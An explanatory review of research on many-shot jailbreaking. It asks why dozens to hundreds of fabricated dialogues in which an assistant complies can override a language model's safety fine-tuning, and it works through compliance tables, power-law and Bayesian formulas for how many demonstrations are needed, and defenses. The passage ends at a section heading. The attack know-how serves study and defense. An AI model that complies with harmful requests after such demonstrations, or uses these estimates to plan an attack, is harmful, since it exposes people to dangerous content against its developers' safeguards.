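# Theories of Why a Few In-Context Demonstrations Can Outweigh Safety Fine-Tuning

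## In-context learning, safety fine-tuning and the puzzle between them

A large language model can acquire a behavior in two ways. Developers can fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behavior, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Or someone can put a few examples in the prompt, and the model will often follow their pattern even though its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning. Developers use safety fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests, but in-context learning can conflict with it. A model that refuses a request when it appears alone may answer it after a series of example exchanges in which an assistant complied.

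It is odd that a few demonstrations can outweigh safety fine-tuning, which uses far more examples. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 110,295 safety prompts in the first stage of fine-tuning its Instruct model and 26,671 in the second. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, put between 4 and 128 example exchanges before each harmful test request. Three of their four models, including an Olmo model, generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose, and the difference was statistically significant with only four examples. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rarely complied regardless of the examples.

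"Few" here can mean several hundred demonstrations, which is still a small number compared with a hundred thousand training prompts. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that models still refused after a handful of example dialogues, but that much longer runs, of up to 256, overrode the safety training. The full study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), used hundreds of dialogues and found that the effect grew in a regular way with their number.

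A demonstration, or shot, is a request paired with a reply. In a harmful demonstration the assistant complies with a harmful request, and in a benign one it helps with a harmless request. The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. Dai and Patel measured it over 1,404 requests, each with two random draws of demonstrations, and used a separate classifier model, WildGuard, to identify refusals.

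### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

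Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights to give a higher probability to each next token in a huge body of text. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that would reduce the error fastest. People wrote most of the training text, for all sorts of purposes, so a base model (the product of pretraining alone) can continue text from many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones.

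Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The attention part of a layer computes, for each position in the text, a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. A second part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the position's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, had 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

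Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. A demonstration can therefore affect a later reply only through attention, and its effect must appear in the residual stream at the positions where the model generates the reply.

### In-context learning since GPT-3

The term comes from the work on GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) contrasted in-context learning with fine-tuning, which typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples per task. GPT-3 was given 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its 2,048-token input, and its weights were not updated. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Input limits have since grown to a million tokens in some models, making hundreds of demonstrations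 possible.

Brown and colleagues meant the term "in-context learning" to be neutral on whether a model learns something new from its input or only recognizes a pattern from its training. That question is still open, and much of the disagreement over harmful demonstrations comes from it.

An instruction tells a model what to do, and persuasion gives it a reason or pretext for doing it. A demonstration shows an assistant doing it, without telling the model to do the same or giving it a reason to. Demonstrations are practical for testing theories because experimenters can count them and vary their content one feature at a time.

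Harmful demonstrations also influence a chat model because they present rule-breaking as the assistant's own earlier behavior. Fine-tuning uses a format that marks each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that user text in training may contain almost anything, but assistant text usually shows the model following its rules.

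### How developers train a model to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to make those refusals more probable. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reply. Using natural logarithms, a reply with probability 0.01 has a negative log-likelihood of 4.6, and a reply with probability 1 has 0. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. *RLSR* (2025) writes the loss as a sum with one term for each token of the reply, given the request and the correct tokens before it.

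Preference optimization starts from pairs of replies to the same request, such as a refusal and a compliant answer, with the better one labeled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first uses such comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores replies. The language model then writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies removing the separate reward model as DPO's main simplification.

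In their standard forms, both methods keep the tuned model near its starting point. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reinforcement learning included a penalty at every token for drifting from the supervised model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and a coefficient β sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues restate an older result that such training would ideally multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

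The consequence is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of one hypothesis's probability divided by its rival's. A 10% chance of compliance against a 90% chance of refusal gives log-odds of −2.2. Compare a complying reply with a refusing one, and the common factor cancels:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (reward for complying − reward for refusing) / β

The added term is finite when the rewards are finite. This kind of training can therefore make compliance very unlikely, but not impossible if the starting model had any chance of complying.

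Practice has partly moved away from this ideal case. *Olmo 3* describes dropping the KL term from reinforcement learning, "as a common practice", to allow freer updates. The Instruct model's reinforcement learning prompts cover instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no safety category, so most of the refusal training presumably happens in the two earlier stages.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and the final Instruct model stood at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the Instruct model. On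 both benchmarks, the base model gave unsafe answers less than half the time, and the later stages reversed part of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning.

### What it means to outweigh training

In the strict sense, demonstrations outweigh safety training when they raise the probability of compliance above one half, where the log-odds cross zero. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put their crossover point there. In a weaker sense, demonstrations outweigh training whenever they raise the probability of compliance at all. A rise from 1% to 5% moves the log-odds from −4.6 to −2.9, a real change that a developer would want to know about, but training still prevails 95% of the time. The word "outweigh" is best kept for the strict sense, and an increase that stays below one half is better described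 as a rise.

If we treat the final Olmo model's 3.9% as a single probability, its log-odds are −3.2, or about 25 to 1 against. The base model's 39.0% gives −0.4, so on this reading all the fine-tuning moved the model by less than three units. The averages understate the distance to the crossing for many individual requests, which will sit much lower than −3.2, but they suggest why a modest amount of text might be enough.

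Few experiments directly measure the probability that a model will comply with a given request. A compliance rate of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance of complying with each request, or that it always complies with half of them and never with the rest. Ackerman and Panickssery track the negative log-likelihood of one particular inappropriate reply, which can change long before the model's actual replies do. But a model can comply in countless wordings, and the probability of one of them does not show when the overall probability of compliance passes one half. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by using yes-or-no questions, where the probability of a single token is the probability of the behavior. Their test is less realistic, however, because agreeing with a statement is very different from writing out a harmful answer.

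### Refusing and recognizing harm

A model that complies with a harmful request may still represent the request as harmful. Researchers can test this because many properties of a text correspond to directions in the residual stream, and moving the model's activations along one of these directions strengthens or weakens the corresponding property. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction for refusal. Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing this direction from their activations made them refuse less and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

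Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a second direction that represents harmfulness rather than refusal. Pushing a model along this direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgment of harm. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families.

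Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. The compliance rate cannot show whether in-context demonstrations do the same, so the signals themselves have to be measured.

### Three explanations

The Bayesian account treats demonstrations as evidence about which behavior belongs in the text at hand. The model starts with what is in effect a prior probability of compliance, and each harmful demonstration adds to the log-odds of compliance. With enough demonstrations, the log-odds can rise above zero, where compliance is more likely than not.

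The implicit gradient descent account holds that demonstrations have the same effect on the output as a training step on them would. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) is an early statement of this idea. If the account is right, a series of harmful demonstrations acts as a small, temporary fine-tuning set that works against the model's permanent safety fine-tuning.

The third explanation, shallow alignment, concerns the safety training instead. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), fine-tuning mainly changes the first tokens of a reply and leaves the probabilities of later tokens close to the base model's, so little resistance remains once demonstrations displace the opening words of a refusal.

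The Bayesian account is a claim about the function a model computes, meaning which output probabilities go with which input, so it can be right regardless of how the model computes them. Implicit gradient descent, taken literally, is a claim about the procedure, and it is wrong if the network reaches the same outputs another way. That is why *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) could pose the matter as a question about real pretrained models. Bigelow and colleagues invoke a distinction of this sort from David Marr, who in 1982 separated what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the mechanism that carries out the algorithm.

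Shallow alignment is a claim about what training left unchanged, and it could be true of a model that never received a demonstration. It explains why a small influence might change a model's behavior a lot. One of the other two accounts is still needed to explain how demonstrations exert that influence, so evidence for shallow alignment does not count against either of them.

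## How compliance grows with the number of demonstrations

Any explanation has to account for how compliance changes as demonstrations accumulate. Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made the standard measurements in 2024, testing Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Developers have since replaced these models, so the numbers are out of date, but later theories are still meant to explain the pattern in them.

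The study used three kinds of test. In the first, Claude 2.0 received demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful requests, followed by a similar request from one of four categories, and a classifier counted the refusals. In the second, all five models answered yes-or-no questions about psychopathy after demonstrations that gave the psychopathic answer. In the third, Claude 2.0 received harmless questions after demonstrations in which the assistant insulted the user. These last demonstrations are not harmful in the strict sense, since only the assistant's reply is objectionable.

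On the harmful requests, Claude 2.0 complied at these rates:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

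Anthropic's summary, that five demonstrations fail and 256 work consistently, overstates how often models comply with harmful requests. Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent or hateful requests after 205 demonstrations. A separate group at Anthropic, using its own code and 200 requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, got a compliance rate of 31% with 128 demonstrations.

Compliance rose faster in the other tests. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. All five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time after about 128 demonstrations.

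### The power law and a worked example

Because compliance rates show little when a model almost always refuses, Anthropic also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful replies. Averaged over many requests, it followed a simple formula in the number of demonstrations, n:

average negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−a) + K

The exponent a sets how fast the curve falls, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, C is the value after one demonstration, and the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, where C sets the intercept and a sets the slope.

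Suppose K is zero and the harmful answer has a probability of 0.1% after one demonstration. Its negative log-likelihood is then 6.9 nats (natural-log units). At a probability of 50% it would be 0.69 nats, a tenth of that. With an exponent of 0.5, the negative log-likelihood is proportional to 1/√n, so the probability reaches 50% at 100 demonstrations.

If safety training doubles the intercept to 13.8 nats, the harmful answer starts at a probability of one in a million, a thousand times lower than before, but the crossing moves only from 100 to 400 demonstrations. Halving the exponent to 0.25 instead leaves the starting probability at 0.1% and moves the crossing to 10,000. In general, the crossing is at (C/0.69)^(1/a) demonstrations, where C is the intercept and a is the exponent, so the exponent matters much more than the intercept once inputs are long.

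The floor matters more than either. If K were 3 nats, the probability would never rise above 5%, however many demonstrations the input held.

This arithmetic suits yes-or-no tests, assuming every question is equally hard. It does not apply to written replies, where Claude 2.0's negative log-likelihoods for one exact text were in the hundreds of nats. Those values may have fallen with more demonstrations partly because the model picked up the replies' style, rather than because it became more compliant. The same kind of model, tuned to be helpful without safety training, wrote both the demonstrations and the replies being scored.

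### Why a smooth curve can look like a jump

In the worked example, quadrupling the demonstrations always halves the negative log-likelihood, but the corresponding probability of compliance rises unevenly. Going from 1 demonstration to 4 raises it from 0.1% to about 3%, while going from 16 to 64 raises it from 18% to 42%. Someone who looked only at compliance would see almost no change and then a steep rise.

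Log-odds behave similarly. Adding one unit to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.1% to 0.27%, and a probability of 50% to 73%. Bigelow and colleagues repeated the personality tests and found this S-shaped pattern, with little change at first, rapid change around 50%, and then a leveling off. They fitted it closely with a Bayesian formula, which is therefore an alternative to the power law for describing similar data. They chose tasks on which they expected the model to get close to 100% within 128 demonstrations, so the curves may end lower on other tasks.

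Small test sets make the jump in compliance look more sudden. Every rate in Anthropic's table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 test requests per category. In a sample that size, a true rate of 0.1% would usually show up as zero. The true rate could therefore have already been rising severalfold over the range up to eight demonstrations, where the table shows only zeros and near-zeros. A sudden rise in the measured rate is weak evidence for a threshold or switch inside the model.

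### What moves the curve

In Anthropic's study, ordinary safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but left the exponent about the same. A higher intercept means that a harmful reply is less likely at the start. (One caption in the study says that the intercept decreases, but the text and plotted curves show it increasing.) The researchers also checked whether reinforcement learning had merely made all the model's probabilities more extreme. Rescaling the probabilities to correct for this shifted the intercept far less than training had.

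They then trained directly against the problem, rewarding harmless replies to inputs that contained up to ten demonstrations and testing with up to 30. For demonstrations with harmful replies, the intercept again rose and the slope stayed nearly the same, so adding more of them still made harmful replies more likely at nearly the old rate. In the supervised version, demonstrations with harmless replies no longer had any effect, presumably because the model already gave such replies without them.

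A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short input limit, as Anthropic acknowledged, but in a model that accepts a million tokens it seems only to increase the number of demonstrations an attack needs. The conclusion about long inputs relies on extrapolation, because the targeted tests stopped at 30 demonstrations and a line that is straight up to 30 can bend later. The training also changed the floor K little, and a higher floor would have given more lasting protection.

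Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and so needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability. This pattern is not general. An appendix to the same study covers an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. A formula with one exponent for all sizes, in which only the floor depended on size, fitted those models well on a set of factual questions and a set of school mathematics problems, but it did not fit the psychopathy questions.

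The power law also held on harmless tasks. The base model behind Claude 2.0 followed it on six sets of questions about trivia, logic, common sense and other subjects. This is some evidence that harmful demonstrations work through ordinary in-context learning rather than a separate mechanism. If so, the effect would be hard to remove without also damaging in-context learning on useful tasks.

A regular improvement in log-likelihood does not guarantee much practical gain, however. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) gave models between 8 and 512 demonstrations of harmless prediction tasks. Over that range, OpenAI's o3-mini gained about 1.8% in accuracy, and it did worse with 512 demonstrations than with 64. GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. These results show that hundreds of extra demonstrations can improve accuracy very little, but they do not refute the law, because accuracy and log-likelihood are different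 measures.

A toy model from Anthropic makes it doubtful that the power law is evidence of a particular learning procedure. In the model, the network first gathers the information in each demonstration at that demonstration's last token. One part of the attention mechanism then averages over all the demonstrations with equal weight, and everything after that depends only on the average. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the average approaches a fixed value, and its typical distance from that value shrinks as 1/√n. Deviations in opposite directions cancel in the expected result, leaving a term that depends on the squared distance and shrinks as 1/n.

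The toy model approaches its limit by a power law with exponent 1, using only averaging and a smooth function. It has no gradient descent or built-in Bayesian inference. Real models may not work this way, and Anthropic left testing this to future work. Even so, because such a simple model produces a power law, predicting one is only weak evidence for a theory. A theory also has to explain why the exponent takes the value it does, and why training changes the intercept much more easily than the exponent.

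### When a handful is enough

"A few" demonstrations can therefore mean about eight for insults, but it took between 64 and 205 before Claude 2.0 answered half the harmful requests in three of the four categories. This may be because safety training suppresses weapons advice more strongly than rudeness.

Even hundreds of demonstrations are sometimes not enough to overcome safety training. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, found that demonstrations overcame the safety training of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna and Starling, but not that of Llama models. Demonstrations did make harmful output more likely on the Llama models, but the probability leveled off while it was still low and stayed there even with a very large number of examples.

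They presented this plateau as contrary to contemporary work, and it does contradict the idea that a long enough input always succeeds. But the formula allows for a plateau when the floor K is above zero. The disagreement is over the size of K, which probably differs between models and tasks. Anthropic tested Llama 2 70B on the personality questions, where it reached nearly 100%. A model can have almost no floor for agreeing with an unpleasant statement and a high one for writing out dangerous instructions.

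Other text in the input can also counteract the demonstrations. On one set of harmful requests, Claude 2.0 complied 61% of the time after 205 demonstrations. When Anthropic put a short warning before and after the input, the rate fell to 2%. Adding 20 examples of refusal instead lowered it only to 54%. The warning's effect suggests that the demonstrations had not simply eroded the safety training, since a few sentences would be unlikely to restore it.

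Later models vary a great deal. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason at length before they answer. Many-shot inputs succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of misuse requests, although OpenAI had not trained the models to resist this kind of attack. The rate reached 25% on a reworded version of the requests, but the researchers considered it debatable whether many of those answers broke any rule.

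Their arithmetic tests avoid that ambiguity. They filled a marked passage with examples of wrong answers and told the models to ignore it. More examples produced more wrong answers, roughly as expected from the power law. But for any given number of examples, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the models spent more computation on reasoning. Anthropic's formula has no term for reasoning, so a curve fitted to a model that answers at once may not apply well to one that reasons first.

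The o1 models are also old now, and their figures should not be taken as the rate for today's leading systems. The effect was still present among open models in 2026, when Dai and Patel found it in Google's Gemma 4 but hardly at all in GPT-OSS-20B. Its current size is therefore best given as a range, from almost no requests in some models to a majority in others. Any theory that predicts the effect in every model has to explain why some barely show it.

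### Whether length alone weakens refusal

Adding demonstrations also makes the input longer. Anthropic's longest inputs of harmful demonstrations ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, far longer than a typical safety-training example. Models may refuse less reliably when inputs are very long, whatever the inputs contain. If so, part of the apparent in-context learning would be a general failure of safety training at unfamiliar lengths.

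*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest evidence that compliance tracks the length of the input more closely than its content. The study tested Llama and Qwen models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, varying length separately from the number and kind of examples. Harmless material often raised compliance as much as harmful material. Compliance also fell over some ranges as examples were added, which is inconsistent with a power law.

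The design weakens the case because most of these tests included an instruction that itself pushed the model toward compliance. With a safe instruction in its place, the models mostly resisted until the input approached their maximum length. The experiments may therefore have measured how input length affects whether models follow a bad instruction despite their safety training, and Anthropic's inputs contained no such instruction.

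Added length also moves different models' refusal rates in different directions, which is evidence against length as the cause of rising compliance. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to tasks for AI agents, which carry out several steps using software tools. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the tested drop is reported inconsistently, as 10% in the abstract and half the starting level in the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also got much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the change in refusals may come from general confusion.

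The content of the context affects safety even when its length is fixed. *LongSafety* (2025) tested 400 instructions, each with random words, unrelated text and related text of the same length. All four models behaved least safely with the related text, while random words and unrelated text gave similar results.

*LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of input length from the effect of dilution, though it tests safety filters and not chat models. When harmless text lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content that the filters caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe passage was repeated to reach the same length, the share fell by only about 18 percentage points. A run of harmful demonstrations resembles the second case, since the harmful share of the input stays high as the input grows.

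Two further results count against input length as the main cause. Llama 2 70B accepts at most 4,096 tokens, yet demonstrations took it to nearly 100% on the psychopathy questions, so the effect does not need a very long input. Dai and Patel also found that compliance rose with the share of harmful demonstrations when the number of demonstrations was held constant and the length of each was capped. Length probably matters in some models near the limit of what they can process, but it cannot explain differences between inputs of similar length.

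## The Bayesian account, in which demonstrations are evidence

In the Bayesian account, a model learns many ways of behaving during pretraining, and when it continues a text, it in effect infers which of them fits. Safety training makes complying with harmful requests improbable but not impossible, and each harmful demonstration multiplies the odds of compliance. If this is right, enough demonstrations will outweigh any safety training that leaves it possible, and it may take only a few.

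### Inferring what kind of document this is

The Bayesian account predates its use in safety research. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces the ability of a model trained only to predict text to learn from examples to the coherence of ordinary documents. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. The paper calls this kind of hidden property a concept. Given a few lines that each pair a famous person with a nationality, the model can infer the biography concept and complete the next line correctly, even though no real biography jumps from person to person like that.

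The prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

With each added example, the weight of each wrong concept falls by a roughly constant factor relative to the right one. Xie and colleagues proved that with infinitely many examples, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one. Their proof assumes stylized pretraining data in which each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens.

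The proof by Xie and colleagues requires that the pretraining data contain the concept and that each example add more information about it than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. They checked this with small networks trained on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts that the training text lacked.

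On this account, demonstrations select a behavior that the model already has, so a model with no compliant behavior would be immune to them. Current models are not immune, because they start from base models that answer many harmful requests. The base version of Olmo 3, for example, answered 39% of them.

In the same experiments, reordering a set of four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. This fits the Bayesian account less well, because independent pieces of evidence should add up to the same total in any order. Real networks can therefore follow the simple formulas below only approximately.

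### Why safety training leaves something to select

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended Xie and colleagues' account, which did not consider fine-tuning, to models with safety training. Training text comes from many sources, so a model learns a weighted mixture of the sources' distributions. Combining the badly behaved sources into one distribution and the well-behaved sources into another reduces this to a mixture of two.

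Any distribution can be regrouped this way, so the regrouping alone tells us nothing about language models. The substantive assumptions are that the two parts can be distinguished from text and that the bad part keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt contains. The weights on the two parts describe the model before it receives a prompt, which changes them, possibly by a lot.

Safety training shrinks the weight of the bad part. In the ideal case, training with a KL penalty always leaves some of that weight. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, but a model that gives zero probability to a fluent reply would be very unusual. The premise that compliance stays possible is therefore probably the least doubtful part of the argument.

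### Counting the demonstrations needed

The rest is Bayes' rule. Suppose that there are only two hypotheses about the assistant in the text: it complies with harmful requests, or it refuses them. The likelihood ratio of a demonstration is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the demonstrations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, then

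posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of demonstration 1 × likelihood ratio of demonstration 2 × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + total log-likelihood ratio of the demonstrations

The probability of the compliant hypothesis is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the log posterior odds. This sigmoid function has the S shape seen in the measurements.

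Suppose the prior odds of compliance are 1 to 10,000, or −9.2 nats in log-odds, and each demonstration adds 1.5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. The probability of compliance is then 4% after four demonstrations, 45% after six, and 78% after seven. If safety training had made the prior odds a hundred times smaller, at 1 to 1,000,000 or −13.8 nats, an attacker would need ten demonstrations to push the probability past 50%, three more than before.

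On the Bayesian account, a few demonstrations can offset the effect of a hundred thousand training prompts because training sets the prior, so training examples and demonstrations need not count one for one. Even a very small prior is a modest number on the log-odds scale, which a few demonstrations can outweigh.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about harmful requests. They write the model as a mixture in which a harmful distribution has weight λ and a safe one has weight 1 − λ. The number of harmful demonstrations k is sufficient if

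k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Here Δ is the minimum evidence that each demonstration supplies, and ε is the largest allowed gap between the model's expected harmfulness and that of the harmful distribution alone. With λ at 1 in 10,000, Δ at 1.5 nats and ε at 0.1, nine demonstrations are enough, slightly more than the seven above because the target is stricter than an even chance.

A similar result holds for demonstrations of refusal, with ln(1/(1 − λ)) in place of ln(1/λ). This term is close to zero in a model that already refuses almost everything, so two refusals suffice with the same Δ and ε. Wei and colleagues connect this to their finding that one or two refusal examples worked as a defense, far fewer than the harmful demonstrations they used to attack.

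The theorem needs three assumptions beyond the mixture:

- A request is equally probable under the harmful and the safe distribution, so only the replies count as evidence.
- Within each distribution, earlier demonstrations do not affect how the assistant answers the current request.
- For every harmful request, the harmful distribution's preferred reply is more probable under that distribution than under the safe one, by a log-ratio of more than Δ. The reverse holds for safe replies.

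The assumption about earlier demonstrations is the hardest to believe, because it makes the fiftieth harmful reply exactly as unlikely as the first under the safe distribution. Language models readily pick up repetition, so after 49 harmful replies, any part of a real model would presumably assign a higher probability to another one. The evidence from each demonstration would then shrink as the input grows, and the theorem's fixed minimum Δ would not hold. The assumption about requests is also doubtful, because a long run of harmful requests may itself be evidence of what kind of document this is.

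The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed to override safety training, so a model that needs fewer is consistent with it. In Dai and Patel's tests, the demonstrations almost never overrode GPT-OSS-20B's safety training. A model whose training is never overridden must violate one of the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem doesn't show which. Testing the account requires measuring the prior and the evidence each demonstration provides.

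Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate both the evidence per sentence and the starting weight of the bad part of the mixture. Their theorem has the same form as that of Wei and colleagues, except that it counts sentences and has log 4 in place of ln 2. They compared Llama 2 13B chat with a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable, which stood in for the bad part. This gave about 20 nats of evidence per sentence, and estimates across all the behaviors they tested ranged from 5 to 20. The estimated starting weights were between e^(−18) and e^(−30), or roughly one in 66 million to one in 10 trillion. Dividing the fitted starting deficit by the fitted evidence per sentence predicted that the bad part would overtake the rest after about three sentences, which was similar to what they observed.

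Twenty nats multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million, which is hard to reconcile with the dozens of full dialogues that Claude 2.0 needed. This is probably because the estimate reflects every difference between the two models' text, including style, and not just how agreeable it is. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned copy is only a proxy for the true component. Their estimate of the evidence per sentence was five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. They took this as a hint that safety training lowers the prior but makes bad behavior easier to distinguish from good, which would undo some of the benefit.

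### Evidence that grows more slowly than the count

With constant evidence per demonstration, the log-odds should rise in a straight line. The measured curves rise more slowly than that. Bigelow and colleagues handled this by discounting the evidence. They first assume that each answer that conflicts with a hypothesis costs it a fixed amount of log-likelihood. If all N demonstrations show the target behavior, its rival collects N conflicts and the evidence is proportional to N. They then multiply this by a discount of N^(−α), which leaves

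log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. (Bigelow and colleagues print the sigmoid with different signs in different equations. With the standard sign used here, more evidence means a higher probability.)

Suppose that γ is 1.5 and α is 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of N. The prior of 1 to 10,000 now takes 38 demonstrations to overcome instead of 7, and the prior of 1 to 1,000,000 takes 85 instead of 10. For the first of these priors, the two versions compare as follows:

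| Demonstrations | Compliance, constant evidence | Compliance, discounted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 78% | 0.5% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 3.9% |
| 38 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The discount makes the prior matter more. Making the prior a hundred times smaller raises the number of demonstrations needed by 47 with the discount, compared with three if every demonstration supplies the same evidence. Lowering the prior is therefore a better defense than the logarithm in the theorem suggests, although a model that accepts hundreds of demonstrations would still cross the threshold.

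The discount comes from an assumption added to Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the negative log-likelihood of the Nth demonstration falls as a power law, because earlier studies had measured that. They calculate the discount from the total over all demonstrations and fit the exponent α to the data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to model how small transformers change during training on three artificial tasks. There the power law described how loss falls with the amount of training data. Bigelow and colleagues apply it to the number of examples in a prompt. This may be reasonable, but their account then assumes the slow growth of evidence rather than explaining it.

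The borrowed power law also conflicts with the formula it helps to produce. In the example above, going from 100 to 400 demonstrations raises the log-odds from 5.8 to 20.8, so the negative log-likelihood of complying falls from 0.003 to about a billionth. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 would only halve it. The two formulas can fit the same data over a limited range, but they cannot both be right for very long inputs.

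A Bayesian account can explain a discount when demonstrations overlap, because ten similar examples provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) covers the case without overlap, using a controlled task with independent examples. The evidence grew in proportion to the number of examples, from 1 to 64. This follows mathematically for an exact Bayesian calculation, but five small transformers trained on the task also gave results consistent with it. So the transformer architecture alone does not seem to cause a discount.

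*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far one or two messages moved language models between answers to arithmetic problems. A second message that agreed with the first added 39% to 71% less than the first had. An exact repeat had little further effect. Under a square-root rule, the second of two equally strong demonstrations would add 59% less than the first, which is within the measured range. The match is suggestive at best, because a message about arithmetic is not a demonstration of behavior.

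*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how models learn the structure of a graph from their input, uses the same formula and also interprets the exponent as diminishing returns from correlated observations. The account still lacks a prediction. Researchers could test it on inputs it had not been fitted to by measuring how much a set of demonstrations overlapped and calculating α from that.

### How well the formula fits

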